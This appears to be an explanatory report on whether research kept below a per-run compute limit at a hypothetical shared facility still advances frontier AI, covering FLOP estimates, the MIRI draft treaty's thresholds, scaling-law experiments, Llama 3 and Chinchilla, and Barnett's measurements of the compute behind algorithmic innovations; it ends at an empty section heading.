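# Small-scale research under a global compute cap: does it advance frontier AI?

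## What does a limit on run size measure, and what does it miss?

Developers make an artificial intelligence (AI) model by training it. A computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, in small steps over a large body of data until the responses are good enough. One continuous process of this kind is a training run. The usual measure of its size is the total number of arithmetic operations the computer performs, counted in FLOP (short for floating-point operations).

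For language models, a rule of thumb gives the size of a run before it starts:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Two of them process the token, as the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a sum. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more. So a model with 4 billion parameters that trains on 400 billion tokens needs about 10^22 FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), and a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times as much, about 10^24. Running a finished model takes only the first two operations per parameter for each token. The rule is rough. It leaves out some of the work on long texts, and if a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

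The training run that produces a released model comes late in development. Researchers first train many small models to compare designs, and they collect and filter data or have an existing model write some of it. Pre-training, the first general stage, then teaches a language model to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader's scores guide changes to its parameters. Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to build models, from the first experiment through the final training run.

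### A global cap with a shared facility

Suppose states agree on a global cap, an international limit on the compute (computing power) that anyone may use to train AI. Universities, companies and governments without large machines of their own would want something in return, so the agreement offers approved users time at a shared facility, a computing centre run for many states. Its operator needs a rule for deciding which jobs to accept. The simplest is a run-size limit, under which the operator accepts a job only if that single run uses fewer than a fixed number of FLOP. Sub-threshold research is research in which every run stays below that limit.

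No global compute cap exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for one as conceptual or in early negotiation, and the politics have since turned against them. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

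Some proposals and programmes come close to parts of the idea. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute, though to reach the frontier (the highest capability anyone has achieved at a given time). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. The US National Science Foundation is setting up an operations centre for its National AI Research Resource, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). The EU and eighteen member states plan to buy computing time jointly from up to seven "AI Gigafactories", according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

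The most useful source of concrete numbers is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty sorts training runs by size. The last column below gives their estimate of how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would take to reach each boundary.

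| FLOP in one training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval, no oversight | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Ban | More than two years |

A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to prevent large changes to existing models. An international technical body could change all these limits and grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

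The upper boundary is a little below the scale of near-frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The boundary was set low as a precaution because nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The same document estimates that a run at the upper boundary costs around a million dollars, which implies that a run at the lower one would cost around ten thousand. Scher and colleagues set the lower boundary high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and they judge that models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

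Besides limiting run size, the draft requires monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and restricts research into better training methods. The hypothetical facility uses the draft's thresholds but not its other controls, so what follows about the facility is not a criticism of the draft.

### Why count FLOP at all

A regulator would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can say with confidence what that is until the model has been trained, and by then a dangerous one already exists. Training FLOP can be estimated earlier, because a developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance, and the rule of thumb turns those choices into an estimate. The estimate also tracks cost and, roughly, capability. Among models built with similar methods and data, those with more training compute tend to be better.

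A limit on run size is also attractive because outsiders can check it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but large-scale training needs physical machines in buildings that draw a lot of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute can be counted and withheld by states, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Checking is still hard between states that distrust each other. Many proposals depend on meters built into chips or on cryptographic proofs of what a chip has computed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither yet exists in a form good enough for governance.

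A shared facility has a much easier task, because the operator controls the machines. It knows how many chips a job used and for how long, and multiplying those two numbers by each chip's top speed gives an upper limit on the job's total computation. Probably the best argument for screening by run size is that the test is easy to run, lets users keep their code and data private from the operator, and treats a physicist and an AI company the same way.

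Even so, someone has to decide what counts as one run. A user could stop at nine tenths of the limit, save the model, and continue the next day under a new job number. To catch this, the operator would have to track saved models from job to job. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run also includes large-scale searches over hyperparameters, the settings (such as the size of each adjustment step) fixed before training. Under that definition, 500 small runs that test 500 settings might count as one run and together exceed the limit. The draft does not specify where such a search ends and a new piece of research begins. A facility that measures each job separately doesn't have to decide, but it also doesn't count the jobs' combined compute.

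### The arithmetic of many small runs

Take a facility with 10,000 H100 chips. Each performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that 40% of the top speed goes into useful work; Scher and colleagues, for comparison, call 50% realistic but optimistic. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The facility then performs

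10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

Dividing the facility's annual compute by 10^22 gives about 12,600 runs a year just under the limit, or 35 a day, none of which needs approval. A single run using the whole facility would take 42 minutes. More realistically, a research group with 1% of the chips could finish a run about every three days, or 126 a year.

The yearly total is 126 times the size at which the MIRI draft bans a single run, and more than twelve times 10^25 FLOP, which about 30 models had passed as of 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. A facility of this size is plausible. The German public supercomputer Jupiter already has 24,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that includes the H100, and the planned European sites would hold at least 75,000 or 100,000 AI chips each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders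 for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

Twelve thousand small runs do not add up to one large model, so a run-size limit is enough if the only aim of a cap is to stop anyone from training a very large model at the facility. The total still matters because researchers learn something from each run and can use what they learn in a run of any size, anywhere.

The limit has two further gaps. It measures only the training compute that a job adds, so a small run may start from a model that already took a very large run to train. By the draft's estimate, there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone could download the parameters of many of them. Fine-tuning a 10^25 FLOP model with another 10^22 FLOP adds a thousandth to its training compute, but the result is nothing like a model trained from scratch with 10^22 FLOP. The limit also covers only training, so it misses jobs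 that run a finished model without adjusting its parameters, even for months on thousands of chips.

### Better methods and the value of a FLOP

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. The usual way to express the worth of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's result:

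compute-equivalent gain = FLOP with the old method ÷ FLOP with the new method, at equal performance.

If the old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach some score on a test and the new one needs 10^22, the gain is a factor of 3. That factor may well differ between small and large runs, so a measured gain is always specific to the run size used to measure it.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that progress of this kind cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year. MIRI adds that more recent data point to a much faster trend. At the slower rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a current run of 10^24 after a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100). Runs of a size that goes unexamined today would then produce models as capable as those from runs the draft now bans. This assumes that progress would continue at the same pace under a cap,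 which is far from certain, since the estimate comes from years when developers could run experiments of any size they could pay for.

Among the advantages of FLOP as a measure, MIRI lists that training compute correlates reasonably well with capability, "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted", as the draft would restrict it. A facility that checks only run size doesn't restrict algorithmic progress. It also gives researchers the compute to look for better methods, and every method they find makes the facility's limit a poorer guide to what a run can produce.

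### Four kinds of permitted work

Four kinds of small-scale work could help the builders of large models. In scaling-law experiments, researchers train a series of small models and fit a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Developers use these formulas to plan much larger runs. Algorithm research tests new network designs, training procedures and ways of choosing data. Other projects build reinforcement-learning environments, each with a task, the software in which a model attempts it, and a grader that scores the attempt. Synthetic data generation uses a model to produce training data for other models. The last two kinds consist largely of writing software and running trained models, so much of that work falls outside a run-size limit.

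Large models remain a concern even under a cap. Some larger runs would continue under supervision, either between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP or under an exception. Scher and colleagues also intend the halt to end once researchers have learned to make powerful systems safe, and their draft lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice. A state might also cheat or never join. In each case, whoever trains the next large model starts with the methods, environments and data that exist by then.

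A facility that refuses every large run gives frontier developers no direct help, but it subsidises them indirectly if its compute produces results that make their later models better or cheaper and that they would otherwise have had to pay for or do without. Suppose that the research group with 1% of the facility uses its whole year of compute, 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, to find a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5, and publishes it. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP could then reach the same result with a third less compute, saving about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 26 times what the group used. That holds only if the gain is still 1.5 in a run ten thousand times larger than any the group was allowed to try, and if the developer would not have found the method anyway.

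## How do small training runs shape the design of large ones?

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. It has to choose the model's size, the amount of data and dozens of settings before seeing the results, so it experiments with small models first. The most formal method is a scaling-law experiment, in which researchers fit a formula to the results of small runs and use it to predict the result of a run hundreds or thousands of times larger.

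Researchers predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows, and researchers average this over a long text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

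### Finding the best size for a budget

With a fixed budget, a larger model means less data. By the rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. A model that is too small can't make full use of its data, and one that is too large doesn't see enough of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described what is now probably the most common way to find the best size in between:

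1. Choose several compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. At each budget, train models of different sizes, and give each one exactly as many tokens as the budget allows.
3. Plot the final loss against model size. The points form a valley. Fit a parabola to them and read off the size at the bottom.
4. Plot these best sizes against the budgets, with both on logarithmic scales. They lie close to a straight line, which means that the best size grows as a power of compute.
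5. Extend the line to the budget of the large run and read off the model size. The rule of thumb then gives the number of tokens.

Researchers can also fit one formula to all the runs at once. The standard one is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which comes only from the unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the small runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two extra terms shrink. If α is 0.34, for example, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%.

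The best size for a budget C follows from this formula. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which is where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N, and then for D, gives

N_best = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β)

D_best = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α + β)

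where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)) is a constant. The exponents a and b add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both are one half, and a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, their results imply a model of about 9 billion parameters and 185 billion tokens.

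With the best N and D for a given compute C, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). At the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, ten times the compute removes about 30% of that part. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on partly reconstructed data, questions both these estimates and their very narrow confidence intervals.

### Llama 3: from 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

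Meta used small training runs to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, which it released for anyone to download in July 2024. According to the company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and found the size with the lowest loss at each budget. It then fitted a power law, in which the best number of training tokens grew as compute to the power of about 0.53. For the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the law gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes about the planned amount of compute (6 × parameters × tokens).

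The published plot shows ten budgets and roughly 130 runs. If there were 13 runs at each budget and the nine smaller budgets were the same as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, the runs at 10^22 FLOP would total 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the runs at the smaller budgets combined would total about half that.

| | FLOP | Compared with a limit of 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest experiments | 6 × 10^18 | 1/1,700 |
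| Largest experiments | 10^22 | At the limit |
| Whole series (estimate) | 2 × 10^23 | 20 times |
| Final training run | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3,800 times |

Meta's series of small training runs used about 0.5% as much compute as the final training run. At MIRI's price of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the series would cost about $200,000. The hypothetical facility with 10,000 H100s could finish it in 14 hours, and a research group with 1% of those chips could finish it in two months. A run-size limit of 10^22 FLOP would not have prevented any of these runs, though Meta might have had to shorten the largest ones very slightly.

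Meta observed that the loss curves get flatter around their minimum as the compute budget grows, so a large model performs nearly as well even if it is somewhat too big or too small. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by reading the individual points off Meta's plot and fitting the full loss formula to them. They concluded that the parabola method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%, which implies that the best model would have had more than 600 billion parameters. Even so, the mistake wasted only 6.5% of the training compute.

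Part of the error arises because the valley is not a true parabola, so unless α and β are equal, the bottom of the fitted parabola lies slightly away from the best size. A bigger problem in Meta's data was that some budgets had most of their models on one side of the valley, or had a valley too shallow to locate well. When Czech and colleagues removed these points, the two methods nearly agreed. Losing 6.5% of the compute means losing 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about twelve times the estimated compute used by the whole series, so a better analysis of the runs Meta had already done would have saved far more compute than those runs used. This assumes that the standard formula still holds at that scale. It also counts only training compute, and a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards.

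### Copying settings from small models to large ones

Besides the model's size, developers have to choose its hyperparameters, the most important of which is usually the learning rate. It controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. The best value tends to fall as models grow. Meta used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 0.00015 for the one with 70 billion, and 0.00008 for the one with 405 billion. So a developer can't simply reuse a small model's best value on a large one.

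The maximal-update parametrisation (μP) is a way of setting up a network so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also works on a wide one. Each value inside a neural network is a sum of the previous layer's values, each multiplied by a parameter, and wider layers have more terms in the sum. A training step moves the parameters in related directions, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out, and the same learning rate changes the output of a wide layer more than that of a narrow one. Under μP, with the most common training algorithms, researchers divide the learning rate of the inner layers by their width and rescale the starting parameters and the final layer to match. A step then changes each layer's output by a similar amount at any width, so the best learning rate before this division stays roughly the same.

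*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned this into a procedure for tuning a small model thoroughly and copying its settings to a large one, without tuning the large model itself. In the best-known test, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7% of the compute needed to pre-train the larger model. With the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 models, that pre-training took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A facility limited to 10^22 FLOP could therefore run the tuning and come close to running the full demonstration.

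Another approach is to tune models of several sizes and fit a scaling law to the best settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, suggest that several such methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings. They trained models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer therefore needs to search hardest at small sizes, where each run uses the least compute. If data grows in step with model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The largest model in the study had only 268 million parameters, so extending the trend to frontier models is an assumption.

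### Choosing data with small models

Developers also use small runs to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. For Llama 3, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform on it. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested that model on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). About half the tokens in the final mixture were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

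Running a whole series for every small dataset would be wasteful, so Meta instead took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset, while lowering the learning rate to zero. The change in performance showed how useful the new data was. Each such test adds about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, well below a facility limit of 10^22. But the first half of the model's training took some 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, if its full run covered Meta's whole collection of about 15 trillion tokens. Users of the facility couldn't train such a model there, but they could download one and run the same test.

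More recent work predicts the effect of a data mixture without a new series of training runs for each one. *InfoLaw* (2026) fits a single law that accounts for data quality and how often the same text repeats in training. Its predictions for mixtures and model sizes outside the fitted data, up to 7 billion parameters, were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at worst.

An accurate loss forecast isn't always enough to choose the best data. Lourie and colleagues point to evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. That makes loss a good way to compare designs. The relationship doesn't hold when the data changes, since one mixture can give a lower loss on general text than another and still produce a model that is worse at programming. Lourie and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limitation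 of small experiments. Meta also found that the value of data can depend on the size of the model. Adding the training problems of a school mathematics benchmark near the end of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 24%, but made almost no difference to the largest model.

### How the first scaling laws went wrong

The first widely used scaling laws were a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer who followed these laws with a thousand times the compute would train a model 155 times as large on just 6.5 times as much data. If both exponents were one half, model size and data would each grow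 by a factor of about 32.

Developers built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, predicted from their small runs that the best model for Gopher's compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run.

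Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, all below 10^22 FLOP. Research under the cap was therefore enough to find that earlier large language models were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. Confirming this took a run of about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, far above the cap.

Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because their experiments were small. Many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and some details that barely matter in large models matter a lot at that size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced their result and then corrected one detail at a time. The reproduction started from an exponent of about 0.88 for model size. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same value before they adjusted for batch size (the amount of text per training step) and got 0.73.

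The first correction was to count the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. This layer turns the model's internal values into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Their vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so in a model with two layers of width 128, the last layer had 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network had only 0.4 million. In their model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the last layer was about 5% of the total. Leaving it out therefore understates the size and compute of small models much more than those of large ones, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.

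The second correction concerned the warm-up, the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should see only a billion tokens in its whole training run. A warm-up that long makes small models seem to need more data than they do, so the need for data appears to grow more slowly with compute than it does. Shortening the warm-up for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60. Much of the remaining gap came from settings that need separate tuning at each model size.

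Hoffmann and colleagues attributed more of the discrepancy to how the learning rate fell during the rest of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all models, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also traces the discrepancy to the small scale of the early experiments.

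Even very small models can be useful for this purpose. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size gave no usable law, 64 gave a rough one, and 256 gave one that was accurate for models up to about ten times larger. Extending the law much further failed because the prediction comes to depend on E, and estimates of E varied widely between samples of small runs. More careful tuning can therefore make up for some of what a facility loses by admitting only small runs, but it takes many more runs and can't remove the uncertainty of a long extrapolation.

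### How accurate are forecasts now?

Small runs can predict a large run's loss very accurately if everything except scale stays the same. Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, fitted a scaling law to small models and published its forecast for a much larger one before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast for that run, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the series included 81 small runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so the largest used 333 times less compute than the final run. Even if all 81 had been of the largest size, together they would have used less than a quarter of the final run's compute.

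How researchers fit the scaling law greatly affects the accuracy of its predictions. *Meta Models* used the same 81 runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones. The standard formula was off by 0.149 on average, Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018, and a method that used a trained model to correct the standard formula's errors was off by 0.009. This last method's error was about 0.005 for the runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, but 0.032 for the one at 10^23. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used the Chinchilla experiments to predict the loss of models above 4 billion parameters from models below that size. A simple power law was off by 1.3% on average, and a more flexible curve by 0.8%.

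Llama 3's extrapolation, from 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is still longer than any of these. But Meta needed it to find a good model size, which is easier than predicting an exact loss because loss changes little with model size near the optimum.

Forecasts of particular skills are less reliable than forecasts of loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement in it can come with a large change in a particular ability, or no change. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Performance on some tasks stays flat and then improves suddenly, while on others larger models do worse. On hard tests, small models often score near zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

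Meta forecast the large model's benchmark scores in two steps. It first used the small runs to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, since this can rise long before the model starts to choose them. It then fitted a curve that converts this probability into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was slightly below the actual result. The second step also relied on the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had taken roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The experiments below 10^22 FLOP were therefore not enough by themselves, although anyone can download Llama 2 and test it without a large training run.

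Several newer methods have narrowed the gap:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark scores directly from compute. From runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP it predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error below 3 percentage points. It had to leave out runs that scored close to random guessing.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many openly available models to predict how scores develop. Across 66 tasks its average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard curve.
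- *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave small models hints, so that they could solve some problems they would otherwise all fail. It fitted one law to model size and the amount of help together, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model would score alone.

Hints are especially relevant under a run-size limit because they let researchers learn something about hard tasks from models that can't yet do them. But a developer planning a run thousands of times larger needs much more than a prediction for a model seven times larger. Forecasts also cover only skills for which someone has a good test.

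### What a developer gains

The most direct benefit of small training runs is that they help a developer make better use of the compute it already has. They help it avoid using 10^25 FLOP or more to train a model of the wrong size, with poor settings or on a worse mixture of data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same training compute, mostly because DeepMind used it to train a smaller model on more data.

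Small runs also make the large run less likely to fail. If losses across a series of small runs don't fall along a smooth curve, the cause is often a fault in the code or badly chosen settings, which the developer can fix while mistakes waste little compute. During the large run, a loss well above the forecast is a reason to stop and look for the cause before using the rest of the compute budget. A series that uses half a percent as much compute as the final run, as Meta's probably did, saves as much as it uses, on average, if it lowers the chance of losing the whole run by half a percentage point.

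Developers can easily reuse the methods from a series of small runs that someone else ran at a shared facility, since anyone can copy the valley experiment or μP from a published paper. The fitted numbers transfer less well because, as MIRI points out, scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality. For a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply about 550 billion parameters and 11.5 trillion tokens, while Meta's law for its own data gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. A developer that changes its data or design substantially should therefore run a new series, and every run in it can stay below 10^22 FLOP.

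## How much compute did past algorithmic advances take to find?

A run-size limit slows algorithm research only if the search for better methods needs large runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first systematic attempt to measure how much compute such research has taken. Its main finding is that compute caps alone would do little to slow the research. This suits the position of Barnett's employer, MIRI, which wants states to restrict the research directly. But Barnett lists the estimate for every innovation, so anyone can redo the count.

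### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. He looked for pre-training methods that these models or their predecessors used, whether or not the papers behind them were famous, and found 36.

For each advance, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP for every model the researchers trained, including those trained only to test the effect of removing a component. A few figures came directly from the researchers. He also recorded hardware capacity, the combined top speed of the chips, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). One H100 chip has about 1,000 TFLOP/s. The Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, was developed on a single machine with eight older chips and a combined 85 TFLOP/s, less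 than a tenth of one H100.

| Category | Number | Example | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| Data and tokenisation | 4 | Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Efficiencies (cheaper training steps) | 7 | FlashAttention, a faster way to compute how tokens relate to each other | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
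| Scaling laws | 2 | Hoffmann and colleagues' laws | 1.05 × 10^23 | No figure |
| Scaling training (use of many chips) | 9 | ZeRO, which divides stored values among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Training procedure | 6 | Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | No figure |

Multi-token prediction used the most compute of the 36 entries. Together, the entries used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of what Meta used for the final training run of its largest Llama 3 model. The hypothetical facility with 10,000 H100s could supply that much compute in a little over four days. If failed attempts made the real total eighty times higher, the facility would still need less than a year.

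### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. He counted an innovation as possible if its experiments used less compute in total than the cap. About half of the 36 were possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that took on the order of 10^21 FLOP. About half were also possible under a hardware cap of eight H100s.

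The hardware result is the weaker of the two. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 innovations, and 14 of those used 8,000 TFLOP/s or less. Of the 12 innovations that took the most FLOP, 10 have no hardware figure. Those 10 probably needed more chips than average, so the true share at or below 8,000 TFLOP/s is likely to be lower than 14 in 23.

Barnett's FLOP cap limits a research group's total compute in a given period. Under one of his example budgets, 10^21 FLOP a month, multi-token prediction would have taken 32 years. The facility's limit is much looser because it applies to each run separately. In Barnett's data, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, so none of their runs can have exceeded a limit of 10^22 FLOP. The two scaling-law projects had higher totals, but their individual runs also stayed within the limit, bringing the count to 26. Barnett's total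 for Meta's series is 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Assuming 13 runs at every budget gives about three times as much, but the largest run is the same size. For the remaining ten innovations, the totals don't show whether any run exceeded the limit, since 10^23 FLOP could be one large run or fifty small ones.

This tally gives the Transformer the same weight as SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens, so half of the innovations isn't necessarily half of the progress. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the Transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data by Hoffmann and colleagues together account for 91% of efficiency gains when extrapolated to the 2025 frontier. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 1/250 of the compute that the facility would allow in one run.

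### Innovations that need almost no FLOP

Nine of the 36 innovations, or 25%, took negligible FLOP. One is SentencePiece, and the other eight are ways to do the same mathematics faster or on more chips. ZeRO is typical. During training, a computer stores several extra numbers for every parameter, such as a running average of its recent changes. Before ZeRO, each chip often kept a full copy of these numbers. ZeRO gives each chip only a share, which leaves room for a larger model. Because the calculation doesn't change, researchers can test the method by running a few steps and measuring speed and memory, without training a model to the end to see how good it is.

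They do need a lot of chips for those few steps. ZeRO used the equivalent of 50 H100s, and PTD-P, which combines several ways to split up training, used the equivalent of almost 480. A hardware cap of eight H100s would have prevented five of these eight innovations.

A run-size limit doesn't restrict this work. A user could test a new way of coordinating 10,000 chips by using the whole facility for 40 minutes and still stay under 10^22 FLOP. Most of these methods are useful only when a model is too big for a few chips, so they mainly benefit developers of large models.

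### A rising trend

Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that used negligible FLOP. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Over the same period, computing performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending on each innovation roughly doubled every year.

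Half the innovations would pass overall, but those from 2024 generally took more compute to find than earlier ones. Of the 28 innovations from before 2024, 23 took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, compared with only one of the eight from 2024.

If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028, again leaving out the negligible ones, will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then. The projection is very rough, since his interval allows for growth by a factor of anywhere from 12 to 130 over four years.

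If the facility set its limit at 10^22 FLOP today and never raised it, a typical project in 2028 would use a hundred times the limit in total. The project could still consist of a few hundred runs that each stay below the limit. A group with 1% of the facility's chips would have enough compute for one such project in less than ten months. The limit would matter if researchers needed single runs above 10^22 FLOP, for example to convince others that a method works in a model of useful size.

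The trend also probably doesn't measure how much compute research needs. In Barnett's data, teams with more hardware used more FLOP, so part of the growth probably comes from researchers using whatever compute they have, which would be less under a global cap.

### What the papers leave out

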